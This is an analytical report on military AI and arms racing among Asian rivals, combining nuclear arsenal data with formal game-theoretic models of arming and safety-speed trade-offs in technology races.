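# Arms Racing and Strategic Stability in Asia: The Role of Military AI

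## What arms races and strategic stability mean, and who faces whom in Asia

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use, from software that advises commanders to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The United States, China, Japan, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan are all working on it. Five of the seven have nuclear weapons, and several have active disputes with one another. No government can see clearly how good its rivals' systems are. Analysts debate whether this uncertainty pushes states to adopt military AI faster, and whether the systems they adopt make war, above all nuclear war, more likely. They borrow most of their terms from the study of nuclear weapons and use several of them loosely.

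### Arms races and stability

An arms race is a military build-up by rivals, each responding to the other. It can be quantitative, in the number of weapons, as when the United States and the Soviet Union amassed tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during the cold war. It can also be qualitative, in the technology of the weapons, as when one side fits its missiles with manoeuvring warheads because the other has improved its missile defences.

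It is hard to prove that two neighbours are arming in response to each other, because both may be buying new weapons to replace worn-out ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list ageing stock, media hype, corporate lobbying and the lack of treaties among the causes of nuclear modernisation, though they think the most important cause is perhaps the wish to keep a secure means of retaliation as adversaries' capabilities improve. AI adds a further difficulty because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, but accept that it could include one in military applications.

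In a security dilemma, steps a state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. For example, a SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation (2025) suggests that China is probably enlarging its nuclear arsenal partly from concern that advanced American conventional weapons could disable it. In response to China's new deployments, American advocates of nuclear weapons are pushing for more deployed warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

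Strategic stability has two senses. First-strike stability means that no rival feels pressure to strike first in a crisis, for example because both sides have submarines that could retaliate even if their forces on land were destroyed. Horowitz (2026) uses the term in this sense in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and stresses that war remains possible but should come only by deliberate choice. Arms-race stability means that no rival feels pressure to build up its forces in peacetime, for example because a treaty caps both arsenals and lets each side check the other's.

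One policy can improve the first kind of stability and damage the second. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have begun to keep a small number of warheads on deployed missiles while it develops an early-warning system, apparently to strengthen its ability to retaliate. If that works, Chinese leaders will have less reason to fear a disarming attack. But the same build-up adds to calls in Washington for more American warheads.

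A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate, such as missiles on a submarine that the enemy has not found. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems. A single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so such missiles tempt leaders to launch early in a crisis.

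Military innovation is a combined change in technology, organisation and doctrine that alters how a force fights. It can fail to happen even when the technology is ready, as in the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began, but leading Union generals distrusted them and preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. Horowitz considers technological leadership less than half of what is needed. A country with the best AI laboratories in its region may therefore still lack the best AI-equipped army.

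### Three uses of military AI

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions, and a person decides. SIPRI distinguishes systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen next and systems that prescribe a course of action. The person keeps formal authority in every case, but even a descriptive system affects the decision because it determines what that person sees.

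An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments, including some in Asia, disagree about exactly which systems the term covers. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), India, Japan and Singapore want the international definition to cover only systems that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, because they fear that a looser definition would include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Any count of autonomous weapons in Asia will therefore depend partly on the definition used.

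AI in nuclear warning and command helps to detect an attack, inform leaders or keep the forces running. Much of this work is secret, but Kristensen and Korda think it is clear that AI now contributes to many such systems. They report that it is currently assumed mainly to do support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than targeting or authorizing launches.

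Separating the uses of military AI helps with analysis, though they could overlap in a war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A decision-support system that recommends striking DF-26 launchers in a conventional war is therefore recommending an attack on part of China's nuclear force, even if its designers didn't think of it that way. Analysts call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement, and it is why AI that has no role in launching nuclear weapons can still affect nuclear risk.

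### The rivalries and their arsenals

The United States and China face each other over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would fight for it. Leaders in such a war might have very little time to decide how to respond. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Department of Defense believes Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and that a warning can reach a command centre within three to four minutes, probably early enough for China to fire back before the missile lands. In November 2025, China reaffirmed its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

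China and Japan both claim a group of small islands in the East China Sea, called the Senkakus in Japan and the Diaoyu in China, which Japan administers. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on the United States to deter a nuclear attack. It also hosts American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan, so the island and Taiwan disputes could merge. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Saalman (2019) described Japan and South Korea as wanting to keep pace with AI and China as wanting to dominate it.

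North and South Korea stopped fighting in 1953 under an armistice but never signed a peace treaty. The North has promised to expand its nuclear arsenal "exponentially". The South has no nuclear weapons. It depends on the United States and on its own conventional missiles, which it plans to use against northern launchers if an attack looks imminent. North Korean leaders therefore have reason to worry about how much of their small arsenal would survive such a strike. SIPRI lists North Korea, India and Pakistan among the states with smaller and less varied nuclear forces, which better autonomous targeting may make more vulnerable to attack.

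India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, mostly over Kashmir. Their conflict in May 2025 was their most significant in decades. It was one of six conflicts between states that SIPRI (2026) counted that year, up from three in 2024. India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional.

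India also disputes a long Himalayan border with China, where soldiers from both sides died in a clash in 2020. India's newer missiles can reach targets throughout China. Measures India directs at China also alarm Pakistan, and South Asian Voices (2026) describes the result as a strategic chain, in which a move between two of the three states unsettles the third. This makes it harder to ease tensions between one pair of rivals at a time.

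The table shows Kristensen and Korda's estimates of the nuclear stockpiles of the five nuclear-armed states in these rivalries. A stockpile includes every usable warhead. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
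| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | none |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | none |

The United States also has 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantling, which brings its total to 5,042. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads. The Chinese and Indian figures for deployed warheads are the least certain in the table because they rest partly on American intelligence claims and inferences from submarine patrols.

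China has the fastest-growing nuclear arsenal, according to SIPRI, and already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It remains far behind both in warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current American stockpile.

### Why AI capability is hard to observe

Outsiders can make a table like this one because the silos, shipyards and airbases that nuclear forces use are large enough to see in satellite photographs. Analysts know from such photographs that India's third and fourth missile submarines are about 16 to 18 metres longer than its first two and have eight missile tubes each instead of four.

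Analysts can learn very little about a military AI system from photographs, because its quality depends on its software, its training data and how well its operators have learned when to trust it. Two drones can look identical even if one's software loses a vehicle that drives behind trees and the other's finds it again. An update can give a whole fleet the better software without requiring a new factory that satellites could detect.

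Official documents fill only part of the gap. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* found that all three governments publish a good deal about AI, including its military uses, but that China and India release little about nuclear command, while the United States releases much more. A strategy paper can show what a ministry wants, but not whether a target-recognition program works in fog or against trucks painted to fool it.

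Analysts also have no agreed measure. They could count deployed systems that use some form of AI, or compare research spending, manufacturing capacity or adoption by business, but these measures give mixed results. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reads them as pointing to an American lead but warns that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

Theorists of war use "private information" to mean what a state knows about its own strength or aims but its rival does not. With AI, both sides may lack some of this information, because a general can misjudge his own drones as well as the enemy's. Horowitz argues that users tend to overrate a new technology early on and may later underrate it after accidents and disappointments.

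Military AI is harder to assess from outside than older weapons, but the difference is one of degree. Observers can learn something about it from exercises, contracts and combat, and nuclear forces are becoming harder to count. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic weapons to each other, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

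### Three claims and four positions

People who worry about military AI in Asia usually argue that rivals cannot see each other's progress, so they rush, and that rushing makes war more likely. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The response claim is that countries adopt military AI because their rivals have it or may have it, which analysts call competitive adoption. The claim would be false if armies were buying AI for other reasons, such as drones costing less than pilots or a shortage of recruits.

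According to the uncertainty claim, countries adopt military AI faster when they don't know the other side's capability. Saalman reported strong psychological effects on countries that suspect they are lagging, which fits the claim, but the evidence is the judgement of experts who met in 2018, before most of today's systems existed. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as declaring that in military AI "speed wins". But commanders are also unsure of their own systems, which gives them a reason to wait, test and keep people in charge. Whether doubt about rivals or doubt about one's own systems affects adoption more is an empirical question.

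The stability claim is that the systems rivals adopt make war more likely. This can be true without an arms race, since one state's new submarine-tracking software may frighten a rival even if nobody was competing to build it. An arms race also doesn't have to make war more likely. Two armies that compete to automate their supply depots may waste a great deal of money without giving either a reason to shoot first.

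Some observers think a dangerous arms race is under way. Dan Smith, then SIPRI's director, spoke in 2025 of a race in which the leader would be "even more elusive and intangible" than last time (quoted in Connected to India's *Study says use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk due to miscommunication*). Others think "arms race" is the wrong description. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also rejects the term, but warns that belief in a race could lead rivals to skimp on testing. A more hopeful school expects autonomy to strengthen defenders and so stabilise deterrence, because large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons could threaten losses heavy enough to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Horowitz argues that the effect depends on how secure a state thinks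 its second-strike force is, and expects the states that doubt theirs most to take the greatest risks with AI.

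## Formal models of arming when a rival's intentions are unknown

Governments can be unsure how good a rival's weapons are and what it intends to do with them. Most mathematical work on arms races is about intentions. The uncertainty claim is about capability, which a separate group of models covers, but the work on intentions is still useful because it shows what must be true for doubt of any kind to make states arm faster.

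### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that later theorists built on:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", which measures how much a country's existing arms slow its further arming. He called g and h "grievance", which makes a country arm even against an unarmed rival. The build-up levels off only if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction.

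If a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l = 0.5, each country wants 10 units of arms plus half of whatever the other has. Both settle at 20 units, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

Richardson's equations have no term for misjudging the other side, so this report adds an illustration. If each country overestimates the other's arms by half, the level at which they settle doubles from 20 to 40. If each thinks the other has twice as many arms as it really does, each wants 10 units more than its rival actually has, so no stable level exists. Underestimating by half changes the level by less, lowering it from 20 to about 13. Because overestimates have the larger effect, even governments with no bias towards alarm will on average end up with more arms than if their estimates were accurate. This supports the uncertainty claim only if governments treat a doubtful estimate as though it were true.

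A third country can also upset the result. Smith points out that three countries may have no stable level even if every pair among them does. The strategic chain linking Pakistan, India and China shows a milder version of the problem. If all three have the numbers above, and India reacts to both of the others while they react only to India, then India settles at 40 and the others at 30. India and either one alone would each settle at 20. Pakistan's arms therefore rise by half because of India's rivalry with China.

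Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. That spending grew exponentially, which the equations allow, but Smith notes that lobbying by domestic arms makers or a shared response to a third country could produce the same curve. Some of the better evidence from more recent rivals comes from India and Pakistan, whose military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction. The pattern then seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Nobody can yet run even this imperfect test on military AI, because x and y would have no agreed unit.

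The countries in these equations also never make decisions. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A stable solution means arms-race stability, not first-strike stability. Richardson thought runaway growth in arms could lead to war, though Smith observes that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

### Telling offence from defence

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis examined when a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. He argued that this depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

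If attack is easier than defence, and offensive and defensive arms look alike, a government that wants only safety has to buy what an aggressor would buy, and its neighbours have to assume it plans to attack. If defence is easier and the arms look different, the same government can build forts without alarming anyone. Where defence is easier but the arms look alike, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, so the competition tends to die down. Where attack is easier but the arms look different, a state can gain by attacking, but its neighbours get some warning.

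Software rates poorly on the second variable. An AI system that breaks into a network to test it can help the owner repair weak points or help an enemy exploit them, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about tools that look for software flaws, and adds that work on defensive AI can shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably. A government that discovers a rival's program inside its systems may still not learn what it is for. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the intruder may want to spy, to destroy or to disable a threat in advance, and may not have decided which. Questioning a captured AI agent might reveal more than today's malware does, but this is less likely if its owner can update it quickly.

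The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how experts built equipment to tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent physical measurement, and that examining a neural network's internal workings doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Large computing centres are easier to find because they need power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips. But according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the same centre may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

 

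Not all military AI looks equally threatening, however, because most weapons have a range that engineers can estimate. A short-range drone on a Taiwanese beach cannot reach China's missile silos, no matter how good its software is. Decision-support systems are harder to judge because they have no such limit, and some uses are inherently ambiguous. For example, software that tracks submarines protects merchant ships from attack but also threatens the submarines that carry a second-strike force.

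### How fear spreads

Jervis's variables describe weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model the leaders who decide whether to buy them. Two leaders choose at the same moment whether to arm or hold back, and each gets a payoff that depends on both choices:

| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader arms | −c | μ − c |
| Leader holds back | −d | 0 |

The leader's own cost of arming is c. The gain from being armed when the rival is not is μ, and the loss from being unarmed when the rival is armed is d. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than μ, because conflict destroys value.

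A leader whose cost is below μ is a committed aggressor, who arms whatever the rival does, while one whose cost is above d is a committed dove, who never arms. Leaders with costs in between want to match the rival, so they would hold back if they were sure the other side would too. But each leader knows only their own cost, and the rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, c̄.

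Let c̄ = 10, μ = 1 and d = 6, so that 10% of leaders are committed aggressors. Now consider a leader with a cost of 1.4, who would prefer mutual restraint. Holding back means a 10% chance of losing 6, an average loss of 0.6. Arming costs 1.4 but brings a gain of 1 nine times out of ten, an average loss of only 0.5. So this leader arms, and so does everyone else with a cost below 1.5. But now 15% of leaders arm, which makes holding back riskier for those with slightly higher costs. The cutoff moves up to 1.75, then to 1.875, and comes to rest at 2. The general formula for the resting point is

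x = μc̄/(c̄ − (d − μ))

and every leader with a cost below x arms.

The table shows how the share of leaders who arm changes with d. The middle column is an added calculation from the same payoffs. It assumes the leaders know each other's costs and choose mutual restraint whenever it suits them both.

| Loss from being caught unarmed (d) | Share who arm if costs are known | Share who arm if costs are private |
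|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 20% |
| 9 | 18% | 50% |
| More than 10 | 19% | 100% |

When d is 6, doubt about the rival's motives adds only five percentage points. Once d exceeds 10, there are no committed doves to stop the fear from spreading, so everybody arms. Yet nine in ten leaders would have preferred that nobody arm.

For military AI, estimates of d rest mostly on belief, since no government has yet lost a major war because its software was worse than its rival's. Hegseth's declaration that "speed wins" implies that d is large. If officials in Beijing and Washington both come to believe this, the model predicts more arming even if neither government has become greedier.

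*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyzed an earlier version of the game and showed that everyone may arm even if committed aggressors are extremely rare. This result requires that, for any level c, the share of leaders whose cost of arming is below c be at least c/d. If too few leaders have low costs, fear stops spreading before everyone arms.

Andrew Kydd's 1997 spiral model, as Baliga and Sjöström explain, has two types of state, greedy states that want war and security seekers that want peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström instead assume that governments vary along a continuous range of arming costs. Their assumption seems closer to Asia, where the cost of arming depends on budgets, access to technology and how much a leader gains at home from looking strong.

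Kydd also let states learn about each other over time, because an early decision to arm or hold back can reveal a state's type. This helps less with AI, because a government has little evidence to offer that it has chosen not to automate its targeting, whereas it can easily show that it has not built a new missile base.

Openness by one side would still help, because Baliga and Sjöström found that fear cannot spread through the whole population if one player's preferences are common knowledge. India and Pakistan appear to have been far from that condition in 1999, when an American research institute quoted in their paper reported that Indians often said Pakistan understood they had no hostile designs. Yet many Pakistanis thought a major Indian attack might threaten their country's survival. This Indian misjudgment is worse than any in the model, where leaders know that their rivals may fear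 them.

### When doubt or talk restrains

In the game above, arms are strategic complements, meaning that a leader is more inclined to arm when the rival is more likely to. Arms can also be strategic substitutes, where the rival's arming makes a leader less inclined to arm. Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty can then help preserve peace by deterring leaders who would arm out of greed. For example, after swapping the numbers so that μ = 6 and d = 1, 60% of leaders would arm to take advantage of a rival they were certain would hold back. Because the rival might arm too, only 40% do.

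Both patterns may exist within one rivalry. American and Chinese work on AI for air combat probably leads each country to do more. But if Chinese leaders would prepare a landing on Taiwan only when they expected weak defenses, the possibility that Taiwan's drones work well gives them a reason not to prepare one.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that rivals who distrust each other can break the spiral through what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Statements at summits may be an example. The result may seem surprising, because every leader, peaceful or not, wants the other side to disarm and will say whatever achieves that.

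Their solution sorts leaders into very tough, fairly tough and normal. Normal leaders sincerely call themselves doves, and very tough leaders also claim to be doves in the hope of catching a rival unarmed. Fairly tough leaders care most about matching what the rival does, so they call themselves hawks, which makes the rival's choice predictable. If both leaders call themselves hawks, neither arms, since each has shown that it is not a committed aggressor. If one claims to be a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. If both claim to be doves, very tough leaders arm and normal leaders do not. Normal leaders no longer arm out of fear because the fairly tough leaders, whose own fearful arming would have alarmed them, have identified themselves.

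If c̄ is again 10, d = 11 and μ = 0.2, then 2% of leaders are committed aggressors, and everyone arms when there are no messages. When leaders can exchange messages, in one solution of Baliga and Sjöström's equations each leader refrains from arming about two times in three. For the same d, no such solution exists once committed aggressors make up about a tenth of leaders. In any game of cheap talk, both sides may also ignore the messages.

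The need for aggressors to be rare is a serious limit. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval accord that held the German fleet to 35% of the size of its own. Hitler never meant to keep it and was, in Baliga and Sjöström's terms, a very tough leader posing as a dove. In Asia the condition is hardest to meet over Taiwan, because China openly wants the island and might gain a great deal from a military lead. Assurances about motives also don't address the danger that a faulty warning system will give a false alarm and lead the other side to attack.

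Messages can also do harm. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a third party who wants conflict and knows how his own country's leader will react. His public provocation makes both leaders more aggressive, even though they know what he is doing, because each expects the other to respond aggressively. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 2000. Militants in Kashmir could play a similar part between India and Pakistan, though an attack that kills people is much more than a message.

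A weak state may gain from leaving its strength in doubt. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that can try to acquire advanced weapons and refuse inspections, and a large state that decides whether to attack. The large state may be an opportunist, which attacks only if it expects little resistance. If inspections always revealed the truth, the small state would have a strong reason to arm against an opportunist. If it can leave its strength in doubt, the doubt gives it some of the protection that weapons would, so it may not acquire any.

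*The Hobbesian Trap* has a simpler version. Suppose that a greedy rival stays away if it sees at least a 30% chance that the small state is armed, while a fearful rival attacks only if it sees at least a 50% chance. A small state with a 40% chance of having armed itself, and no inspectors to reveal whether it has, is safe from both. If its status became known, the fearful rival would attack if it was armed and the greedy rival would attack if it was not. If the thresholds were reversed, no probability of being armed would deter both.

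North Korea once used ambiguity in this way. The 2008 paper quotes a North Korean vice foreign minister telling visiting American scientists that the United States might act if they went home and said the North already had nuclear weapons. North Korea has since built up its arsenal, so ambiguity did not replace weapons in the end.

The model also applies only loosely to AI. Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes, so a state that stays silent about its weapons does so by choice. A state doesn't have that choice if its rivals can't verify its software. It may deter an opportunist with rumours of a capable drone swarm, but it can't reassure a fearful neighbour by proving that the swarm doesn't exist.

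### When states can use what they build

Many models of arms races cannot show whether arming leads to war. In a draft paper, *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) criticizes models based on the Prisoner's Dilemma for giving neither side the option to attack. In that game, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. Kydd's models include the option to attack but only one round of arming.

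In Fearon's own model, each of two states decides in every period whether to add a unit to its stock of arms, and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Two similar states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. At that point, the number of units each state has is the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). Each state builds one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, two if it needs twice as many, and eleven if it needs only 1.1 times as many.

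This build-up does not lead to war unless reaching stability would cost so much that both states would rather fight immediately. A state that failed to keep pace would be in more danger than one that did.

Fearon treats a rival's ability to build unseen as equivalent to an advantage for the attacker, since both increase what a state can gain from a sudden buildup. Software updates that satellites cannot detect make such buildups easier, so rivals would want a bigger margin of safety. In Fearon's main model, states know each other's preferences perfectly, so poor visibility can speed up arming even without doubt about motives.

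In Fearon's model, war can break out during the race if the states differ, as when a greedy state faces a security seeker and each is unsure whether the other will build next. In his five worked examples, the chance of war is below 2% at the outset and between about 2% and 46% if both sides have already built once. If instead one state can build faster, as India can compared with Pakistan, both may be certain to build at first, and the risk of war comes later. These results apply better to a conventional war over Taiwan than to a nuclear exchange, because the winner in the model takes over the loser's territory and resources. No state could expect to do that after a nuclear war between two states with secure second-strike forces.

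### Leaders, publics and missing numbers

In Baliga and Sjöström's basic game, each side has one leader who answers to nobody. An extension they wrote with David Lucca adds citizens who can remove a leader. In this version, a full democracy is peaceful towards a peaceful rival but harsh towards a threatening one, because frightened voters want protection. A dictator reacts less strongly to threats. The most aggressive governments are those in between, whose leaders lose power if they look weak but not if they start a fight. If this is right, Japan and South Korea may respond more sharply to Chinese and North Korean military AI than the basic game suggests.

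In the basic game, each government's cost of arming is also unrelated to its rival's. But cheaper chips or a freely available AI model would lower costs across Asia at the same time. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold under such a shared change as long as governments still differ enough in other ways, as China, India and Pakistan seem to.

Nobody has measured d, μ or the spread of costs for any government in Asia. In the example above, raising d from 6 to just over 10 increases the share of leaders who arm from a fifth to all, and no intelligence service could say which value of d is closer to the truth in Beijing or New Delhi.

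## Formal models of technology races when a rival's capability is unknown

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) examine uncertainty about a rival's capability, rather than its intentions, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They study two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon, and find that knowing more about a rival can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

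### Trading safety for speed

Each state starts with a research capability, x, which reflects its wealth and military budget and cannot change during the race. Every value from 0 up to a maximum, μ, is equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. A state with a capability of 1.2 performs at 0.2 if it takes every precaution and at 1.2 if it takes none. The largest capability gap a weaker state can close is therefore 1, and only if it takes no precautions while the stronger state takes them all.

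The better performer is more likely to win, but luck matters too. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is decisiveness, which measures how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. (Both m and μ meant something else in the previous section's models of arming.) If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

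The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works. Emery-Xu and colleagues call η enmity. If η is 0.9, a rival's success is worth 0.1 to the loser, barely better than a disaster. Enmity can be high because two governments loathe each other or because the technology would greatly shift the balance of power. For a new fighter jet, η would be fairly low even between bitter rivals.

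"Disaster" here means an accident, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. An accident could start a war, for example if faulty software gave a false warning of an attack. But no state in the model decides to attack, so the results are relevant to the stability claim only to the extent that accidents lead to war.

### What each side knows

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare three situations: neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. They think the second is closest to real races.

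The differences are easiest to see when decisiveness is so extreme that the better performer always wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already solved this version for teams of AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*. A state that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), capped at 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by η, again capped at 1. The table applies these formulas to a state with a capability of 1.4 when η is 0.9.

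| What the state knows about its rival | Safety it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 |
| Rival has 1.3 (gap of 0.1) | 0.11 |
| Rival has 0.8 (gap of 0.6) | 0.67 |
| Rival has 0.2 (gap of 1.2) | 1 |

In the second row, the leader lowers its safety to 0.11 because at any higher level the laggard could profitably overtake it. In this limit the laggard's safety is 1 − η times the leader's, or 0.011. If the laggard cut its safety further and won, its expected payoff would be below 0.011, whereas letting the leader win gives it 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011, so it has no reason to go lower. When the gap is 1.2, the laggard could not win even by abandoning all safety, so the leader can be careful.

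Openness therefore leads rivals to take fewer risks when their capabilities are far apart, but more when they are close. Whether it helps overall depends on which case is more common, and that depends on μ. The next table shows the chance of disaster before either competitor's capability is determined, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two competitors with η = 0.9.

| Highest possible capability (μ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
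|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 60% | 75% | 73% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

In the bottom row, openness doubles the risk. When each state knows only its own capability, weak states are the careless ones, and a weak state can win only if its rival is also weak. If μ is 3, the chance that both capabilities are below 0.3 is 1%. When all capabilities are public, states are careless if their capabilities are close, and for the same μ the chance that they are within 0.3 of each other is 19%.

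Enmity also affects the chance of disaster. If μ is 1.44 but η falls to 0.5, the same formulas give 36% when each state knows only its own capability and 31% when everything is public.

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager proved that it is never riskier than the case where each state knows its own capability, at any level of decisiveness. A state that cannot judge its own strength doesn't know whether it is so weak that it needs to cut corners. This partly supports the idea that commanders' doubts about their own AI systems slow adoption, even if doubts about the enemy's systems speed it up. The strength of that support depends on how ignorant real states are. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat total ignorance as a lower bound on knowledge, since governments usually have some idea of what they can build. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that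 it was close to the truth for AI research, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Armies that have used AI in combat presumably know more about their own capability.

### How decisiveness changes the answer

Few real races are certain to go to the better performer. When decisiveness, m, is lower, states gain less by cutting corners, so they do it less. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that risk rises with m in the two cases where rivals' capabilities are hidden, unless the risk is zero. For the case where capabilities are public, they proved only that risk is higher when the better performer is certain to win than when m is near zero. In their simulations, this risk rises steeply, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

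The effect is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and both know it. A calculation added here, using the same payoffs, puts each state's safety level at 2/(mη), capped at 1. With η at 0.9, both states take full precautions when m is 2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and to 0.11 when m is 20.

For μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and riskier above it. As m falls, close rivals who can see each other quickly become more careful, because sacrificing safety no longer wins the race reliably. Rivals who cannot see each other adjust more slowly. The winner among them is usually well ahead, so a modest change in m hardly alters its chances. A lower m also lets weak states win by luck more often, and secrecy is what makes weak states careless. (With these numbers the two cases come together again when m is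 extremely large, as the middle row of the table shows.)

In the model, hiding capabilities leads to more corner-cutting if military AI is not very decisive, which is consistent with the uncertainty claim. But if military AI is highly decisive and rivals are often closely matched, hiding capabilities can reduce corner-cutting. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the missile gap of the 1950s and the launch of Sputnik.

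The calculation also assumes that both states know m and agree on it. In practice governments have to guess, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add risk without any benefit. They suggest extending the model to states with private beliefs about decisiveness, since a government that thinks m is low might still cut corners if it expects its rival to think m is high. An American official who says that speed wins could lead Beijing to cut corners whether or not Chinese officers agree.

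### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, states make one choice and cannot wait for the technology to become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets states wait, and close races then look less dangerous.

The model has two states, each with a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 that both can see. In every period, each state may move up a level by chance. Each also decides whether to field the technology now or hold off, and if it fields the technology, how capable a version to use. The most capable version a state can build is also the riskiest, because the state has had the least time to study it. A state at level 3, however, has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

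In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the laggard fields its best system now, the chance of disaster is 11%. If it first catches up to level 2, it can field an equally capable system with a 1% chance of disaster. A patient laggard would wait, but if losing would be very bad and its present system has a decent chance of winning, it fields that system anyway. The leader may then take more risks too in order to finish first. In these conditions, disaster is less likely when the two states are level than when one is ahead. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's system is too weak to win, the laggard holds off, and the danger increases when it catches up. If enmity is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe.

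The two models disagree about deeply hostile rivals with similar capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find them the most dangerous pair when capabilities are public, while Stafford and colleagues find that they may be safer than a leader with a capable laggard behind it. The disagreement depends on whether a state that holds back this year can expect to field a safer system next year without losing in the meantime. That expectation seems reasonable for most military software in peacetime, but much less so for a government that expects a war within months.

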